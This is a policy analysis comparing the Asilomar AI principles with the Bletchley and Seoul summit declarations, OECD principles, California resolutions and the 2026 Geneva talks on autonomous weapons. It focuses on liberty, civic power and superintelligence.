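Governments regulate AI companies, but they also build AI, buy it and use it on people. Four Asilomar principles would restrict these activities. Principle 13 protects people's liberty when AI is applied to their personal data. Under principle 17, whoever controls highly advanced AI should not undermine civic life. Principle 18 opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Principle 23 would allow superintelligence only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization".

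The Bletchley and Seoul declarations leave out autonomous weapons and superintelligence. On liberty and civic life, they replace the Asilomar Principles' specific limits with general support for rights, freedoms and, in one text, democratic values.

### Autonomous weapons and the scope of the summits

Toby Walsh told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that militaries around the world were already in an arms race. He was especially worried that they would field "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians, and that despots and terrorists would use it too. Stefano Ermon of Stanford, another signatory, did not want weapons to become deadlier through techniques he had helped to develop.

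If Walsh was right about the "stupid AI", the most worrying weapons of 2017 had little to do with the subject of the summits. Before the Bletchley meeting, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* announced that the summit would deal with certain types of AI system, chosen for their risks. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that Britain deliberately limited the meeting to the safety of frontier foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. A drone that recognises a tank and dives at it can run on much simpler software than these models.

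But this scope still allowed governments to address weapons. Their definition of frontier AI includes some specialised systems "that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", which would cover a sufficiently advanced autonomous weapon. Military use also came up at Bletchley. The UK government listed it as a "further risk" in the chair's summary, though it was not the main subject on either day.

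Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit limited their concern about AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons to "non-state actors". Their concern covers a terrorist group that asks a model for help with a nerve agent, but not a defence ministry that builds a swarm of autonomous drones.

### "Commercially or publicly available"

In Seoul, governments also limited some of their statements to AI that is "commercially or publicly available", or "commercially and publicly available" in the leaders' texts. The Bletchley Declaration does not contain this phrase. The table shows which passages have this limit.

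| Passage | What governments wrote about | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial Statement, paragraph 1.2 | Their role in setting up frameworks to manage risks | "Commercially or publicly available" frontier models |
| Ministerial Statement, paragraph 1.2 | Their role in promoting outside evaluations | Frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks |
| Ministerial Statement, paragraph 1.2 | Their role in identifying severe-risk thresholds | Frontier models in general |
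| Seoul Declaration, paragraph 6 | Environmental sustainability | "Commercially and publicly available" systems |
| Statement of Intent, paragraph 2 | The safety work of public institutes | "Commercially and publicly available" systems |

On a plain reading, the phrase excludes a model that a defence ministry builds for its own use and one that a company keeps for its own staff. This exclusion matters little in the Seoul Declaration, where the phrase limits only a clause on the environment. It matters more in the Ministerial Statement, because a government would put actual rules in a framework for managing risks. In the Statement of Intent, the phrase describes the systems that the safety institutes' research, testing and guidance are meant to make safer.

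The sentences on evaluations and thresholds have no such limit, so governments could apply a severe-risk threshold to a military model without contradicting what they agreed to in Seoul. The phrase may refer to military models or to research prototypes, but none of the texts explains it or mentions armed forces. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, explicitly exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

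The phrase does not exempt everything an army does with AI either. If soldiers use a commercial chatbot to sort intelligence reports, the ministers' frameworks could cover that use because the model is commercially available. A dispute of this kind arose in the United States in February 2026, when the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic an ultimatum over its refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark responded that people's rights and safety should not depend on what one company decides, and he asked lawmakers to put such limits into law. The limits that Anthropic, a private company, had set matched principles 13 and 18 fairly closely.

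### Weapons talks outside the summits

Governments can reply that they discuss weapons in other forums. On 1 November 2023, the same day as the Bletchley Declaration, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Egypt's representative said after the vote that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people.

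Two years later, governments came close to the wording of principle 18. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), they expressed concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race", and about such weapons spreading to non-state groups and making it easier to start a war. They also reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Support was therefore 93% of participating countries, above the 90% threshold FLI used at Asilomar.

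A UN resolution on military AI more generally did slightly better, with 167 votes in favour, 5 against and 5 abstentions. Of the countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, only Israel and the United States voted against it, and only Saudi Arabia abstained. But voting for it committed countries to little, since it mainly arranged informal exchanges in Geneva.

Support was much lower for another Assembly resolution, which demanded more specifically that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that when the disarmament committee voted on it in November 2025, 115 countries were in favour, 8 were against and 44 abstained. The United States voted on these resolutions under a later president than the one in office for Bletchley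 and Seoul.

Governments have also made several non-binding declarations on military AI. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea hosted a summit in The Hague on the responsible use of military AI, where the United States launched a political declaration that dozens of countries later endorsed. Britain and other countries welcomed the Hague summit when they met at Bletchley. South Korea hosted the second military summit in September 2024, four months after the AI Seoul Summit, and many participants endorsed a "blueprint for action", though China did not. A smaller group of countries signed a declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons in Paris in February 2025, the same week as the AI Action Summit there.

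This division of labour explains why officials did not negotiate weapons rules at Bletchley or Seoul, but not why they wrote nothing about autonomous weapons. The Seoul ministers cited the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, both of which diplomats had negotiated elsewhere. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders listed six other bodies and forums for cooperation on AI, including the UN, the G7 and the Council of Europe. They could have added a clause supporting the UN's weapons talks without taking a position on how those talks should end.

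### The Geneva review conference of November 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In September 2026, a group of government experts working under the convention agreed on a text about autonomous weapons. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country had chaired the talks, called it an important step towards regulation (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Later that month, at a New York forum whose sponsors included FLI and six governments, ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin in November.

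The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year, while the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating rules to limit killing by machines without human control. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the changes to the proposal during the week.

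| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" suggested in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
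| Saturday, by 3:30 am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority supported the binding protocol at the start, but by Saturday morning countries had agreed only to spend two more years on an instrument that might or might not be binding. Russia reportedly would not accept the word "negotiate". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rely on what delegates told him about closed meetings. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that the agreement uses the word "elaborate" and does not commit countries to binding rules.

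The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could also see the glass as half empty. Tegmark complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". By the end of 2026, governments were still discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere but had not agreed on any new binding rules there.

A treaty might not have prevented an arms race anyway. If two rival countries agreed that a human must approve every strike, each could still build 100,000 drones and would still have a reason to build them faster than the other. Most of the proposals in Geneva were about how to fight lawfully, so they would have addressed Walsh's worry about civilians better than his worry about an arms race. Limits on the number or range of the weapons would do more to slow a race, but would be harder to check. Anna Hehir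 of FLI told NPR that some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are easy to buy or even make, so criminal groups could join the race too.

It is unclear how much armies already use weapons that choose their own targets. According to the same report, remote human operators still control the drones that kill civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few places. Both accounts could be true, because an army can have such drones and still keep a human in charge of most attacks.

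### Liberty and personal data

Under principle 13, the use of AI on personal data "must not unreasonably curtail people's real or perceived liberty". A city's police might install face recognition cameras in its main square, store the images securely, follow the local data law and never arrest anyone for protesting. But if people know that the police can now identify everyone in a crowd, half of those who would have gone to a demonstration might stay at home. They would have lost no legal freedom, but they would feel less free, and the word "perceived" brings that loss under the principle.

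The word "unreasonably" gives the police a defence, since they could argue that the cameras help them catch violent criminals. The principle does not specify who should judge what is reasonable. Even so, the police would have to explain why this use of AI justifies the loss of liberty.

The summit texts do not address that question, and none of them mentions surveillance. Governments mentioned privacy at Bletchley, and in the Seoul Declaration, as published by the UK government, leaders called for international cooperation to protect and promote "fundamental freedoms and privacy", among other things. None of this language would require the police in the example to turn off any cameras.

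The Seoul ministers refer to international human rights law, which is binding, unlike principle 13. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on the subject, bars states from interfering arbitrarily with people's privacy and requires them to respect the right of peaceful assembly. In a country that has joined the treaty and has independent courts, that law gives the protesters a better chance than the Asilomar principle would.

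But the ministers referred only to obligations that each state already had. Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates agreed to the statement but had not joined the covenant at the time, so their people had fewer treaty rights to rely on, and the sentence gave them no new ones. Principle 13 is not limited to existing obligations. A reader in any country could cite it against a government, though only as an argument.

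### Power over civic life

Under Principle 17, people who control highly advanced AI should use the power it gives them to "respect and improve, rather than subvert" the social and civic processes that keep a society healthy. The principle does not name those processes, but elections, courts and a free press are obvious candidates.

A president who wanted to cancel an election would need thousands of officials, soldiers and technicians to go along, and the plan would fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems did most of those jobs and obeyed the president, human refusals would matter much less, and the president would not need to deceive any voters. Like the small team in Tegmark's story about Prometheus, the head of an AI company could gain similar power if the government came to depend on the company's systems.

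The Bletchley Declaration mentions AI that can "manipulate content or generate deceptive content", and frontier systems that may amplify disinformation. A government or an AI company could damage an election by spreading false stories, but the declaration does not discuss what control of a powerful system would allow its owner to do.

According to the chair's summary, some people at the summit suggested that AI's effects on society could be an urgent threat to democracy, and several expected people to use models to interfere with elections. Britain and other countries also welcomed the Council of Europe's work on a treaty covering AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. It binds the countries that ratify it, which makes it much stronger than principle 17, but it does not cover national defence.

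In the Seoul Declaration, leaders of ten countries and the EU called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". This is close to the part of principle 17 about improving civic processes, but the declaration omits the principle's warning against subverting them. The word "democratic" does not appear in the other three summit texts, including the ministers' statement of the following day, which a larger and more varied group of countries agreed to.

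Anthony Aguirre of FLI testified in 2021 that people often push aside dangers to liberty and civic life. The summit texts partly support this. Governments mentioned both subjects, but their agenda for action at Bletchley focused on the safety of frontier models. They planned tests for dangerous capabilities but no comparable check on who controls the models or how those people use them, so a model could pass every safety test and still give its owner too much power.

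FLI has continued to campaign on the subject, publishing the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. The declaration warns against replacing humans in more and more roles and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". It is blunter than principle 17, which accepts that somebody will control highly advanced AI and says they should use their power well.

### Superintelligence for one state or for everyone

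Under principle 23, superintelligence should benefit everyone and serve "widely shared ethical ideals". None of the summit texts uses the word "superintelligence". The Bletchley definition of frontier AI has no upper limit, so it would cover a superintelligent system, and the system's developers would have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. But nothing in the declaration specifically rules out a carefully tested system designed to give one country military control over the others.

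The closest phrase to principle 23 in the Bletchley Declaration is "for the good of all", and most governments would say that they already develop and use AI that way. The principle's reference to "one state or organization" is harder for them to accept, because a government that pays for a powerful system usually wants an advantage over its rivals. The principle also rules out that advantage for companies, which have commercial reasons to race each other.

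In its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, FLI moved to a different demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that this can be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which includes the text, shows 134,015 signatures, about 23 times as many as the Asilomar principles. The initial signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

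| | Principle 23 (2017) | Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Summit texts (2023–2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May development go ahead? | Yes, for the right purpose | Not until two conditions are met | Not addressed |
| Safety | Not mentioned | Broad scientific consensus | Developers of frontier AI are responsible |
| Public consent | "Widely shared ethical ideals" | "Strong public buy-in" | Not required |
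| Who should benefit | All humanity, not one state or organisation | Not specified | All people, from AI in general |

Principle 23 restricts the purpose of superintelligence, but a developer can claim a good purpose without having to prove it. OpenAI, for example, says its mission is to make sure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. Under the 2025 statement, developers would have to convince scientists and the public before the ban could be lifted.

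But the statement leaves out the part of principle 23 that would most restrict a state, which is that superintelligence must not serve only one country. Under the statement, one government could build a system and keep most of the benefits if scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree. Americans might support an American superintelligence that people in Kenya or China would reject. Principle 23 would rule out that system if it served only the United States.

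The 2025 statement is also much further from the summit texts than principle 23 was. Governments could have added most of principle 23 to the Bletchley Declaration without stopping any project. To adopt the statement's demand, they would need a definition of superintelligence, a way to detect work on it and the power to shut that work down. In Seoul, by contrast, ministers promised to support advances in AI.

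### How far governments spared themselves

The summit texts weaken or omit all four principles. They also tend to attribute the danger to other people, such as terrorists, or to the models themselves, and to present governments mainly as the ones who will manage it.

The pattern has exceptions. Governments kept principle 11 on human rights, which restricts states more than almost anyone else. The weapons conventions that the Seoul ministers cited also limit states. A government that used AI to design a nerve agent for war would break the Chemical Weapons Convention, whatever kind of model it used and whether or not the model was for sale. The ministers referred to "relevant international law, such as" these treaties, so their wording could also cover humanitarian law, which already applies to autonomous weapons.

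The omissions benefited companies as well as governments. Principles 13, 17 and 23 would restrict both, and the race avoidance principle, which governments also left out, is addressed only to teams of developers. If governments had wanted only to protect their own freedom, they would have had no reason to leave it out.

The pattern is clearest for weapons. In Seoul, ministers reaffirmed the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, which nearly every state had already given up, but did not mention the autonomous weapons that leading military powers were still developing.

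## Why the texts differ: state priorities or the way such texts are written

Governments had reasons to leave race avoidance, autonomous weapons and superintelligence out of the summit texts, since they want economic growth, military strength and the freedom to regulate as they choose. But other differences between Asilomar and the summits could have produced the same gaps. FLI needed the support of 90% of its invited participants for each principle, while the hosts at Bletchley needed the consent of every government, including China and the United States. The Asilomar principles address researchers, developers and society at large, while the declarations are agreements between states. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between Asilomar and Bletchley, also made advanced AI a subject for heads of government.

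Comparing Asilomar with Bletchley can't separate these explanations, because the two texts differ in both who wrote them and what kind of document they are. Three other documents are more useful, since each has something in common with both. The California Legislature's resolution *ACR 215* (2018) endorsed all 23 Asilomar principles. Forty-two countries adopted the AI principles set out in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent the British government a draft declaration for Bletchley, which FLI published in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023).

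| Subject | California, 2018 | OECD, 2019 | FLI's draft, September 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race avoidance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | No | No | No |
| Superintelligence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Catastrophic risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sharing benefits or reducing inequality | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
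| Mandatory outside audits | No | No | Yes | No |

The three subjects that governments dropped at Bletchley are also missing from the draft by FLI, which had organised the Asilomar conference.

### What FLI proposed for Bletchley

FLI's draft opens by stating that increasingly powerful AI poses potentially catastrophic risks, that governments must lead in reducing them, and that no country can contain them alone. It then lists five commitments, on further meetings, research funding, national safety strategies, a global agency and information sharing by companies. The draft doesn't use the word "existential" either. It also leaves out privacy, human rights and shared benefit, so on those subjects the Bletchley Declaration is closer to the Asilomar principles than FLI's own draft is.

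FLI was still interested in the missing subjects. In its covering letter, it complained that "we remain locked in a race that has only accelerated". Elsewhere in the document, it cited a survey of 738 AI scientists, who in aggregate gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass human abilities in all domains before 2060. It advised Britain to keep weapons off the agenda because a treaty process was emerging elsewhere and too many issues could hold up progress on civilian AI.

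So people who cared about all three subjects left them out when they wrote a short text on AI safety for governments to sign. This is good evidence that a text's audience and occasion affect what it covers. The evidence is strongest for weapons, because FLI explained why it left them out. It also weakens the suspicion that governments kept weapons out of the summits only to protect their own armies, though some may have welcomed a reason to leave them out.

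The draft is a weaker defence of the governments on race avoidance. FLI did not ask companies to cooperate, but it did ask for mandatory independent audits of potentially dangerous systems before release, which would also reduce the advantage of cutting corners on safety. The Bletchley Declaration contains neither the race-avoidance principle nor an audit requirement.

The next table compares FLI's main requests with what governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul.

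| FLI's request | What governments agreed |
|---|---|
| Meet again in six months | They met in Seoul in May 2024, the month FLI had suggested |
| Increase public funding for safety research | Support for research, without a sum |
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | A plan to develop proposals |
| Require independent audits before release | Encouragement of testing and evaluation |
| Monitor large concentrations of computing power | No commitment |
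| Restrict open-source AI above certain capabilities | No commitment |
| Adapt liability law to AI | No commitment |
| Design a global agency for advanced AI | No commitment |

At Bletchley, governments agreed to meetings, research and further study but avoided promises to make law, leaving each country to choose its own approach. The declaration's non-binding form did not require this, since a government can promise to legislate in a text that no court will enforce. State priorities explain this difference well, because FLI's draft for the same meeting would have been just as non-binding and included the commitments that governments left out.

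The same thing happened in Seoul. On FLI's behalf, Bello (2024), in *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*, asked for joint risk thresholds, outside evaluations, a coordinator for the safety institutes and "compatible binding guardrails". Ministers adopted thresholds and evaluations, at least as plans, and the institutes' network eventually got a coordinator, but nobody agreed to binding guardrails. FLI published its list the day before the summit, when it already knew the titles of the texts, and may have tailored some requests to what it expected governments to accept. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of FLI's influence. The request for binding rules is more informative, since FLI can hardly have expected governments to grant it overnight.

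Another document from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) helps to show how the addressee affects what a text covers. FLI gathered 41 people from 25 non-profits, universities, companies and international organisations to prepare a submission for the UN's Global Digital Compact earlier in 2023. The submission has a section on shared prosperity, but FLI's draft for Bletchley a few months later had nothing on the subject. The other participants may have asked for that section, but FLI was willing to submit it. It evidently thought that sharing wealth was a subject for the UN rather than for a safety summit.

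### When every government has to agree

A sentence is harder to keep under a unanimity rule than under a 90% threshold, even if the voters are equally likely to support it. Suppose each participant independently has a 97% chance of accepting a sentence. A group of 155 people is almost certain to reach 90% acceptance, but the chance that all 29 parties at Bletchley accept it is 0.97 to the power of 29, or about 41%. For the 11 parties to the Seoul Declaration, it is about 72%.

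Governments don't decide independently, and one objection from the United States or China probably counts for more than several from smaller countries. Negotiators can also rewrite a sentence until nobody objects, as they did at Bletchley when they turned the passage on AI systems that seek influence into one about "unintended issues of control". Requiring unanimity should therefore lead governments to soften more principles than they omit, and they did change far more of the Asilomar principles than they dropped.

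The Seoul Declaration is a rough test of whether Chinese objections kept subjects out of the summit texts. China did not take part in the leaders' session, and the signatories were the EU and ten countries with broadly similar politics. Their declaration refers to "democratic values", which the Bletchley Declaration does not, but it still has nothing on race avoidance, autonomous weapons or superintelligence. A Chinese objection can't explain those omissions in Seoul. An American, British or French objection could, because all three governments took part in both meetings. The test is only rough because the agenda in Seoul was also different, with innovation as one of its main goals.

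Even the absence of "democratic values" from the Bletchley declaration is weaker evidence of state priorities than it looks, because China had already accepted the phrase. In Osaka in June 2019, G20 leaders, including China's, welcomed AI principles drawn from those the OECD countries had adopted a month earlier. Under these principles, people who develop and use AI should respect "human rights and democratic values". The Seoul ministerial statement also omits the word "democratic", although China did not sign it. China may have become less willing to accept such language by 2023, or Britain may never have proposed it.

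Voting rules seem to have mattered more for weapons. In 2025, states expressed concern about an arms race in a resolution of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In Geneva a year later, where any state could block an agreement, they did not even agree to negotiate. The rules were not the only difference, since the resolution was not binding and the Geneva talks could have led to a treaty. But most states were willing to endorse something close to principle 18 when objectors could not block it.

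A text that needs unanimous agreement can still be specific. The OECD also works by consensus, and its members agreed on wording about inequality, dignity and labour rights that is more specific than most of the Bletchley Declaration. They had several months to draft it, and most were rich democracies with similar laws.

### California's two resolutions

California's legislators did not need any foreign government's agreement to endorse the Asilomar principles. Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced the resolution, ACR 215, in April 2018. The Assembly passed it in June and the Senate on 30 August, with no votes against it in either house. The legislature thus endorsed principles on race avoidance, preventing an arms race in autonomous weapons, and developing superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity.

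This shows that elected politicians can accept the principles that governments later dropped. But the vote was very easy, because the resolution expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" and created no duty, budget or agency. California does not conduct foreign policy or buy missiles, so principle 18 did not constrain it. Principle 5 was more relevant, since several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in the state, but the resolution did not require them to do anything. Legislators also had to accept or reject the whole list, whereas diplomats at a summit can strike out one sentence and keep the rest.

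The California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), a second and almost identical resolution, shows how little attention such a measure may get. The Assembly put it on the consent calendar, a list of measures that members normally pass without debate, and adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August. The Senate referred it to its judiciary committee nine days later, and it went no further, so only the 2018 resolution has the support of the whole legislature.

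Committee members received an analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023), which stated that the measure did "not speak specifically to the existential threat" that AI researchers had warned about that May. Yet the analysis reprints Principle 21 in full, and that principle names "catastrophic or existential risks". No organisation registered support or opposition. If the committee's own staff missed the principle on existential risk, the vote of 74 to 0 is poor evidence that members had considered it.

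The two votes still help in judging the effect of ChatGPT. The same chamber supported the same 23 principles without opposition in 2018 and again in 2023, when AI was constantly in the news, so the list had not become unacceptable to politicians. It is unclear why the Senate did not adopt ACR 96. On the day the Senate sent it to committee, the state filed the California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023), which affirmed the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". The Blueprint deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's right to an explanation or a human alternative. Senators may have thought one set of principles was enough.

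California's example fits two explanations equally well. The principles may have remained intact because no other government had to agree to them, or because California gave up nothing by endorsing them. Telling these explanations apart would require an example of a national government with an army and a large AI industry endorsing the full list on its own.

### What governments wrote before ChatGPT

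The OECD principles show what states wanted to say about AI when few of them were thinking about systems like ChatGPT. The OECD (2019) announced them on 22 May 2019 as the first AI guidelines agreed between governments. All 36 members adopted them, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. An expert group of more than 50 people had met four times to work out what the principles should cover. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), the group included representatives of 20 governments and people from business, labour, civil society and universities. A committee of government delegates then drafted the text from the group's conclusions.

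The five OECD principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. On several present-day subjects they go further than the summit texts. They mention dignity, which none of the four summit texts does. They call for "reducing economic, social, gender and other inequalities", which is closer to Asilomar principle 15 than anything about access to computing power is. They also say that people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output, which goes further than Asilomar principle 7. But the OECD countries wrote nothing about catastrophic risk, self-improving AI or superintelligence.

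The text also states economic aims openly. Governments wanted a stable policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate", and they hoped to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Companies should therefore compete to be the most trusted, whereas under principle 5 they should cooperate. The OECD countries had taken this more favourable view of competition three years before ChatGPT, and without a Chinese delegation present. Of all the evidence on race avoidance, this most favours state priorities as the explanation.

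Government texts moved closer to the Asilomar principles on danger over time. The OECD's 2019 principles did not mention catastrophe, but the governments at Bletchley recognised the potential for "catastrophic" harm. In May 2024 the OECD countries added intentional misuse to their text and revised it to say that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". ChatGPT and its successors therefore help to explain why governments took up part of Asilomar's long-term agenda, but they can't be the reason governments left out the rest.

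In 2024, by contrast, the OECD countries replaced their 2019 call for the "capacity for human determination", which could include deciding whether to use AI at all, with "human agency and oversight". The summit texts also emphasise oversight over the choice in Asilomar principle 16. Oversight may have seemed more practical to ask for because general-purpose AI was by then in use in so many places.

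FLI did not complain about the gaps in the OECD principles. Kumar (2019), in *FLI May, 2019 Newsletter*, wrote that "FLI strongly endorses the OECD principles", noted "their many similarities to the Asilomar Principles" and praised their emphasis on safety. In The Hill's *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*, Jessica Cussins Newman, an AI policy specialist at FLI, called them "surprisingly comprehensive" and "judiciously forward-looking", and was particularly pleased that the Trump administration had signed. Pressman and Lashinsky (2019), in *Data Sheet—Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*, were less impressed, describing the principles as "mostly fluffy stuff". FLI's enthusiasm suggests that it did not treat a government text's silence on superintelligence as a rejection of its own views.

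FLI's 2022 reservation concerned a later OECD project, a survey for classifying AI systems by their features and risks. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the OECD Survey to classify AI systems* (2022) describes how FLI staff tested the survey by filling it in for two systems. One was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, used by a firm to write tailored Facebook posts and discourage people from voting. The other was an imaginary open-source system that exceeded the average human in intelligence and creativity.

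The OECD form could rate both general systems and open-source models as low risk. It had questions about a system's purpose and users, but a general system has no single purpose, and no one can list an open-source model's users in advance. FLI concluded that the OECD had designed the framework "with narrow-AI in mind", meaning systems built for one kind of task. It recommended new questions, such as whether a system could learn autonomously or replicate itself. This criticism supports the explanation from timing. Officials who had mostly seen face recognition and credit scoring wrote a form suited to those systems and did not consider more general ones.

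But the OECD principles also left out advanced AI by choice. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a blog post about the 2024 revision that gives its authors' own views, says that the principles deal with "tangible AI risks" such as cybersecurity and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The OECD studies those scenarios in other ways. The post also explains that the drafters avoided the word "ethics" because its meaning varies between cultures, and that non-binding principles let each country adapt them to its own circumstances. Principle 23, which refers to "widely shared ethical ideals", would not have fit this approach. By 2024 these were deliberate drafting practices, and they would shape a government text even if every official involved were worried about superintelligence.

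### Researchers and officials on both sides

The explanation from state priorities assumes that researchers wanted one thing and states another, but not everyone who voted on the principles at Asilomar was a researcher. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Lin, who took part, described "an incredible nexus of luminaries and industry captains". He mentioned the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. He also doubted that AI researchers formed a community at all. He called the field "a Frankenstein-stitching together of various communities", with no shared training, licence or code of ethics.

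Lin signed the list with many doubts. He agreed with principle 21 in general, but worried that multiplying an enormous harm by a tiny probability, such as 0.000001%, could mislead people about how much effort a risk deserves. On principle 16, he did not think people always needed meaningful control over an AI system's decisions. On principle 23, he expected everyone to insist that their own ethics were the best. Dan Weld also signed, despite his doubts about the urgency of superhuman AI. The Asilomar list could satisfy people with such different views because it included 23 principles. If FLI had asked them to agree on eight, as in its draft for Bletchley, they might well have argued over the long-term ones.

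The participants also included heads of the companies that the principles were meant to guide. FLI has since become warier of such arrangements. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which it published in 2026, demands that AI companies have no "undue influence over rules that govern them". It also repeats principle 7 almost word for word and adds that people should be able to find out "who is responsible". FLI's position in 2017 depended partly on who attended, and it changed when the coalition changed. Blue and Hogan's complaint about the Asilomar guest list partly resembles what FLI now asks of governments.

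Before Bletchley, FLI advised Britain to balance companies' views with those of independent experts from universities and civil society. Britain invited FLI along with other civil society groups. But on the eve of the summit, more than 100 other organisations and individuals signed an open letter coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a "missed opportunity", dominated by a few large companies and by speculation about remote dangers, while workers and communities already affected by AI had little say.

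FLI and the signatories of that letter both wanted stronger regulation, but for different reasons. FLI wanted binding law to address catastrophic risks. The letter's signatories thought governments were already giving those risks too much attention compared with harms such as unfair dismissal by algorithm and discrimination in policing. FLI had suggested a session on such harms, with speakers on the Australian and Dutch welfare scandals, in which automated systems wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money, but its draft declaration did not mention them. A government that wanted to satisfy civil society at Bletchley would therefore have had to choose between these groups' priorities.

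AI researchers disagreed just as openly, and those on each side could claim to speak for the field. FLI's draft called for limits on releasing the most capable models as open source. Yann LeCun, who had been at Asilomar, signed a Mozilla statement that week arguing that openness makes AI safer and that tight control by a few companies would be dangerous. Several Chinese academics at the summit signed a call for stricter measures than the declaration contained.

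Officials also differed in how they used the word "existential". On the first day of the summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech in London about the full range of AI risks. She asked whether a faulty algorithm that cost an elderly man his health insurance was not "existential for him". She was extending the word to existing harms, while others at Bletchley were discussing human extinction. If the American government preferred her meaning, that could be one reason the word is not in the declaration, which all 29 parties had to accept, although no public record confirms this.

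In some institutions the two groups overlap almost completely. The OECD's expert group on the future of AI has three co-chairs: Stuart Russell, who was at Asilomar and whom FLI proposed as a speaker for Bletchley; Francesca Rossi of IBM, who has also sat on FLI's board; and an official of the German government. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) records that some members warned against an arrangement in which the OECD makes standards and developing countries only receive them. That disagreement was about who writes the rules, and a researcher or an official could have been on either side.

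In November 2024, people at another OECD meeting still disagreed about how likely and urgent the risks of artificial general intelligence were. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, a participant's account on his company's website, reports a "notable divide" among "policymakers and researchers", but does not place all the researchers on one side.

### What studies of AI principles have found

Studies of much larger collections of such texts make it easier to see what is usual. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, analysed 84 documents from companies, governments, universities and other organisations. No ethical principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half: transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. The documents often used the same word for different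 things, and they differed on why a principle mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out.

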